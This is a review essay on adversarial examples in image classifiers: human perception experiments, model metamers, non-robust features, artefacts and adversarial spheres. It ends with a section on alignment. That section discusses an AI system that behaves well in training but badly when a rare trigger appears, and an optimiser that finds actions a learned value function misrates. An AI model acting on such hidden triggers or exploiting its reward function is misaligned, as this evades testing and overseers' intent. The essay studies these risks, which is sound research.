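Larger perturbations made with a robust model can change people's answers outright. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed photographs using standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second, then asked viewers to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They recruited 119 people in total.

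At an $L_2$ budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from a robust network stopped viewers from naming the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, viewers chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect at the same budget. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, didn't work either.

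The targeted attack also worked on unrelated internet photographs (55%) and on random noise (70%), though some of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing. Viewers had to pick one of nine categories, so choosing "crab" doesn't prove that someone saw a convincing crab.

These changes are small only compared with the distance between photographs, which is typically about 130 for ImageNet. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, which viewers can see. Surprisingly, random perturbations of the same length do not impair people's ability to recognise objects.

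People were also less sensitive than the models, needing about twice as much perturbation to make errors at the same rate as a second robust network trained from a different random start. Training with a budget of 3 produced the most efficient perturbations for people, ahead of budgets of 1 and 10. This pattern resembles the peak in gradient alignment at moderate robustness.

The experiment helps distinguish non-robust features from imperceptible ones, since the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't depend on human perception. At a budget of 30, an attack can remove the signs of a dog that viewers rely on, so a feature that measures those signs could be non-robust but perceptible. At a budget of 2/255, a non-robust feature may be too faint for anyone to identify.

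### Images that only the model treats as equivalent

A model can resist perturbations and still ignore differences that matter to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such cases using metamers, physically different images that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. They made the metamers from white noise by the same kind of activation matching that Engstrom and colleagues used, then had groups of about 20 people sort the images into 16 categories.

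If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise its metamers as easily as the original photographs. For standard networks, people recognised metamers from deeper layers less often, and their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) at the last layers, although the networks gave the metamers the same labels as the photographs. Metamers remained hard to recognise when networks were trained on larger datasets or without labels. Adversarial training made them much easier to recognise, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not produce the same improvement.

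Across 26 visual models, more robust ones had more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.73), mainly because adversarially trained models differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A sample of 25 could miss a moderate relationship, but another comparison also suggests that recognisability depends on more than robustness. Two modified versions of an older network, AlexNet, were equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. The version with more recognisable metamers had extra filters to stop fine detail from producing false patterns when the network shrinks its internal images.

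Other networks usually couldn't recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. Much of the mismatch with human perception therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have similar quirks, but testing this in the same way would require access to a person's neural responses. Changes to training and architecture reduce the quirks in networks, so the quirks don't seem to be an unavoidable part of recognising objects.

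### Where robust models and people disagree

Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet models confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty participants chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

Each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten participants agreed, the models matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

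This result follows partly from the experiment's design. Two models always disagree about each picture, so a participant's choice must match exactly one of them, and average agreement across the four models has to be about 50%. One model could still have done much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated choices that followed a single model's predictions, that model matched about 86% to 88% of them. It is therefore informative that none of the four stood out as more human-like.

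A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models agreed among themselves only 67.2% of the time. Their accuracy under attack didn't significantly predict their agreement with people. But the researchers had selected the pictures because they confused robust models, so the 14-point gap may not apply to ordinary photographs.

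Adversarial training constrains a model's predictions in small regions around the training images, but these generated images can lie well outside those regions. A model can therefore meet its robustness target and still put the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" somewhere people would not.

### Between generative and discriminative training

Learning which images are probable, as well as which labels belong to them, might give a network some guidance in those distant regions. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested mixtures of the two objectives using the energy-based reading of a classifier. The joint probability of an image and its label splits into two parts:

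$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

Discriminative training raises the first part and generative training raises the second. The researchers trained 11 networks of the same type, varying the generative weight $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and setting the discriminative weight to $1-\alpha$. They also rescaled the generative part so that both parts had a comparable influence on the networks' parameters.

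In all six comparisons with people, the best $\alpha$ lay between the extremes. It was about 0.3 for relying on the parts of an image that people find informative, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous CIFAR-10 pictures. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best mixed networks followed the shape about 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

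The failure of both extremes is only limited evidence that a generative objective helps. With $\alpha = 1$, training uses no labels, so the network can hardly do well on tasks that require classification. Nine of the 11 values also lie between the extremes, so if the best value on each of the six benchmarks were random and independent, all six would fall there about 30% of the time. The gradual changes with $\alpha$, and the gains over purely discriminative training with the same architecture and data, are stronger evidence.

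None of the six benchmarks measures resistance to adversarial perturbations, and the best $\alpha$ varies with the task. The ImageNet versions took a compressed code from a separate, pretrained network as input instead of pixels. That network alone did worse than the mixtures, so it doesn't explain the improvement, but the results may not hold for classifiers that take pixels as input.

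## Whether input attacks reveal flaws in what training learned

An attack changes the picture and leaves the weights alone. Whether its success shows that something went wrong in training depends on what the perturbation exploits. The argument for treating attacks as evidence about training has four premises:

1. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label.
2. Some of these patterns are brittle, and the weights come to depend on them for ordinary pictures.
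3. Standard attacks change those same patterns.
4. A different training objective changes what attacks find.

If all four hold, an attack reveals part of what the network learned.

### How strong the evidence is

Training rewards any predictive pattern, because the loss depends only on how well the network's output agrees with the label. But a network doesn't necessarily learn every such pattern. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some of the patterns behind adversarial examples might be learnable only by certain architectures.

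Networks trained on the fixed-target dataset can classify real photographs, which is strong evidence that brittle predictive patterns exist. Mouton and colleagues found similar evidence in medical images, though without a fixed-target test. It is less certain how much networks depend on these patterns for ordinary pictures, because a network can be sensitive to a pattern without relying on it. Suppose a pattern usually has a size of 0.02 and a weight of 10, so it adds 0.2 to a class score that leads its rival by 5. Deleting the pattern from ordinary photographs would change very few answers, but an attacker who shifts it by 0.6 lowers the score by 6 and reverses the answer.

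There is moderate evidence that standard models rely on non-robust features. A standard CIFAR-10 network did badly on test images with fine detail filtered out, and adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Both results have other possible explanations, since filtered images are unlike the training images and adversarial training may generalise less well.

The mislabelling experiments also support the claim that standard attacks change predictive patterns, because only the perturbations could have taught the new networks to classify real images. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, had already connected attacks to predictive patterns by another method. For each class, they collected points on the decision boundary, where the class's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and calculated the directions in which the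 boundary curved most on average. Moving an image along one of these directions changed the class score in much the same way whatever the image showed. For example, faint diamond stripes made a network label a deer "frog", and a different pattern made it label frogs as other animals. The boundary was nearly flat along most directions, and moving an image along them had little effect.

Jetley and colleagues conclude that a network can't keep its full accuracy if it suppresses its response to the influential directions, so it must use them on ordinary pictures. However, they used an attack to find the boundary points, so their method starts from points that attacks reach. The connection is also weaker for very small perturbations. At a perturbation size of 1/255, most successful attacks on the standard network that Crawford and colleagues tested were bugs.

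Plenty of evidence shows that training objectives affect what attacks find. Attacks on adversarially trained networks produce recognisable changes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports different brittle patterns for different objectives. This alone is weak support for the claim that attacks reveal flaws in what training learned. Attacks follow gradients that depend on the weights, so almost any change to training, even a new random initialisation, will alter the result. The evidence is more informative when the change is predictable, as when moderate robust training makes gradients look more like the object.

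The four premises support the conclusion that attacks with the usual budgets often exploit something the network learned from the data, but that a successful attack doesn't show what it learned. Occasionally a person can tell from the altered picture, as when raising a classifier's "horse" score produced blue sky. More often the perturbation looks like noise, and finding out what it contains takes further experiments.

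### Learned from the data or only present in the weights

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained on the same images. The shared data can't explain this weakness, so the conclusion does not apply to every attack.

The weakness must still lie in the network's weights, because the network's answer depends only on the weights and the picture. Crawford and colleagues describe bugs as blind spots of one particular set of weights. A successful attack therefore shows that a weakness is present in the weights, but not that the network learned it from the data. The weaknesses in the table all lie in the weights, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

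| Weakness | Main cause | After retraining from a new random start | Ordinary accuracy if removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brittle predictive pattern | A regularity in the data | Usually returns | Falls, unless robust patterns are sufficient |
| Bug in one network | Random start and details of training | Different bugs appear | Probably doesn't fall |
| Memorised labelling error | A wrong label | Returns if the network fits the label again | Probably doesn't fall |
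| Interference between features | Too few dimensions for the features | Returns if the features overlap in the same way | Falls if the network has no spare capacity |

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a particular network has to worry about all of these, but someone deciding whether to change a dataset needs to know which of them an attack exploits.

### Errors by the objective and errors by intention

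A network can be flawed in two senses. It can do poorly on its training objective, meaning its average loss is high on pictures like those in the dataset, or it can fail to do what people wanted. Using a brittle pattern that predicts the label is not a flaw in the first sense, but it may be one in the second.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". People choose the measure of similarity that makes a perturbation count as small, and ordinary training gives the network no information about that choice. The same reasoning applies to explanations of a network's decisions. Some methods make these explanations clearer by imposing human expectations on them, which hides patterns the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations can't be both faithful to a network and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on brittle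 patterns. They conclude that making networks robust and interpretable requires building human expectations into training.

Using a brittle pattern is not an error by the training objective, but calling the problem "human" makes it sound more subjective than it is. People choose the perturbation budget, but not what the photograph shows. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a network that labels it "frog" is wrong.

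A model that relies on brittle patterns can also fail without an attacker, as Mouton and colleagues found with tissue images altered by, for example, blur. A hospital whose scanner differed from the one used for the training images would consider this a failure whether or not its doctors could see the patterns involved.

### Real patterns and artefacts

A pattern can predict labels without being a property of the objects in the pictures. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Buckner argues that researchers had considered only two possibilities, real patterns and random noise. He adds a third, artefacts, which are regular, repeatable effects of how an instrument interacts with the world.

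The Doppler effect is one of his examples. A train's horn seems to fall in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who doesn't know about the effect will think the horn changed, while someone who does can use the shift to work out the train's speed.

Another example comes from using a sum of smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump. The sum overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner imagines a heart recording in which the overshoot could help someone time the heartbeat, but could cause a serious mistake if someone used the recording to set a pacemaker's voltage. Whether an artefact is an error therefore depends on what people use it for.

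Some patterns that people can't perceive are real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three, and can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that people miss. Non-robust features could be real patterns like these contrasts, or artefacts like the overshoot. The mislabelling experiments don't show which they are, because artefacts can also be predictive.

Buckner suggests analysing the same data with many methods and putting more trust in patterns that recur. Later experiments partly apply this test, with mixed results. Networks that differ only in their random initialisation agree about most standard perturbations at 8/255, which suggests that the patterns are real, but networks with different training objectives agree much less, which suggests that the patterns are artefacts of supervised learning. Buckner anticipated this difficulty, noting that researchers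 can't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

Networks trained on photographs filtered to keep only high frequencies can still classify many of them, so some of the predictive detail is in the photographs themselves. That detail could still be an artefact of the camera or of image compression. If photographers tended to use one kind of camera for birds and another for cars, traces of the camera would predict the label without being part of either object.

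Buckner's clearest candidate for an unwanted artefact is Goh's contaminated feature, because its robust part alone would predict at least as well.

### Why attacks find what training leaves hidden

A network can contain a dependence that ordinary pictures almost never trigger, and an attack that finds this dependence may exaggerate its practical importance. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an extreme case from *Adversarial Spheres*, a study by Gilmer and colleagues. The network had to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million samples. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that should have fitted between the spheres, but most of its axes were too short or too long, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side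 of it.

A simple calculation shows how a classifier can be wrong along every axis and still almost never make a mistake. Suppose each point has 500 coordinates and the classifier answers "inner" when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} a_i x_i^2 < 1 .$$

If every $a_i$ were 0.8, the boundary would be a sphere of radius 1.12, and the classifier would be perfect. If instead half of the $a_i$ are 1.2 and half are 0.4, the boundary's semi-axes have lengths of 0.91 and 1.58, so none of them ends between the two spheres. But a random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is still about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The classifier gets such a point wrong only if the sum is at least 1, which is nearly eight standard deviations higher, so it would almost certainly make no errors on ten million random points.

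An attacker can cause an error by making the coordinates in the first group about 22% larger and those in the second about 29% smaller. The sum then reaches 1 and the classifier's answer changes, even though the point is still on the inner sphere. The point has moved 0.26, while two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

These errors can survive because an ordinary training step follows the average gradient over a batch, so any change to the weights has to suit many pictures at once. If the network already classifies them all correctly and confidently, the average gradient is close to zero, and training does almost nothing to correct a dependence that rarely matters. An attack, by contrast, only has to change the answer for one picture. It can adjust every pixel value in whichever direction helps, so hundreds of small dependences that would normally cancel out add up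 instead.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that when a network's stored features overlap, ordinary training keeps the average interference between them low, while adversarial training limits the worst case. They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it.

A successful attack is therefore a poor guide to how often a network will fail in ordinary use. The classifier in the calculation would practically never fail on random points. Its errors matter if someone searches for them or if the inputs change. Davis adds that such errors matter for understanding a network even when nobody expects an attack. People may believe a network has learned to recognise birds when it has learned a different category that happens to match birds in ordinary photographs.

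### What the results suggest for AI alignment

Some interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, see attacks as a tool for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They worry that a system could behave well in training but badly when a rare trigger appears. The weights would contain the mechanism for the bad behaviour, but ordinary testing might never activate it. Searching over inputs, or over the network's internal activations, is one of the few ways to look for it.

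The sphere calculation shows why such a search can succeed where random testing fails. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since stronger attacks later broke the defences that had withstood earlier ones. Some of the same researchers also conclude from non-robust features that people may never intuitively understand everything a network does if it relies on useful patterns they can't interpret.

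Davis is more concerned about AI systems that do the searching themselves. Even if a learned function nearly always judges correctly whether an ordinary action is good, a system that searches for the highest-rated action may find an unusual one that the function rates wrongly. Optimists point out that image generators give faces nostrils, even though nobody programmed that detail. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* replies that generators produce typical examples of their training data, a task where nobody would expect this kind of failure.

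The essay also quotes a 2018 disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce functions with "weird squiggles" that a powerful search could find, and doubted that more computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a network must be larger and train on more data to resist all perturbations than to classify most pictures correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis thinks Christiano may turn out to be right, because the large perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with robust networks also changed people's answers.

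That result shows that robust networks and people share some sensitivities, but the networks may also have others that people lack. Small perturbations still cause even the best robust models to misclassify many images, so neither prediction has been settled.

One commenter on the essay argues that adversarial training treats only the symptoms and would be hard to apply to human values. Adversarial training requires correct labels and a perturbation budget within which the label stays the same, and a powerful AI system choosing how to act has no such budget. Asking people to judge every case would be slow, and experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that human judgement may have adversarial examples too. Another commenter doubts that many real categories have smooth boundaries, since a tiny change to a business plan can determine whether the business makes a profit.

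Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a "warmup problem" for alignment. After more than a decade of work, networks still don't classify all possible images as people would. They suggest that making AI systems follow human values across all possible images and texts may be even harder.

They also tested CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that matched a caption with a score of at least 0.6, about twice the typical score for a real photograph and a simple caption. For "a photo of a bedroom", the resulting images looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of a possible 150,528. A caption of meaningless letters gave much the same result. So the problem isn't limited to classifiers with fixed labels. But real photographs rarely score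 near 0.6, so the test doesn't show how CLIP handles ordinary images.

For language models, Salvatore and colleagues only conjecture that a vast number of meaningless word sequences would make a model confident about any given next word, and they did not measure anything about values.

An AI system of any kind can be right about nearly every ordinary input and wrong about inputs that a search selects, as the spheres show without using images. The rest of the argument extends beyond image classifiers only by analogy, because image classifiers have agreed labels and a perturbation budget that keeps the correct label fixed, and judgements about actions often have neither. None of these works shows that an AI system's learned values depend on brittle predictive patterns like those in CIFAR-10.

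Researchers could look for such patterns with a version of the mislabelling experiment. They would take a model trained to predict which answers people approve of, then make small changes to bad answers until the model rated them highly, and to good answers until it rated them poorly. They would then train a second model on the altered answers and their new ratings. If the second model could predict people's approval of unaltered answers, the changes must have contained patterns that really predict approval.
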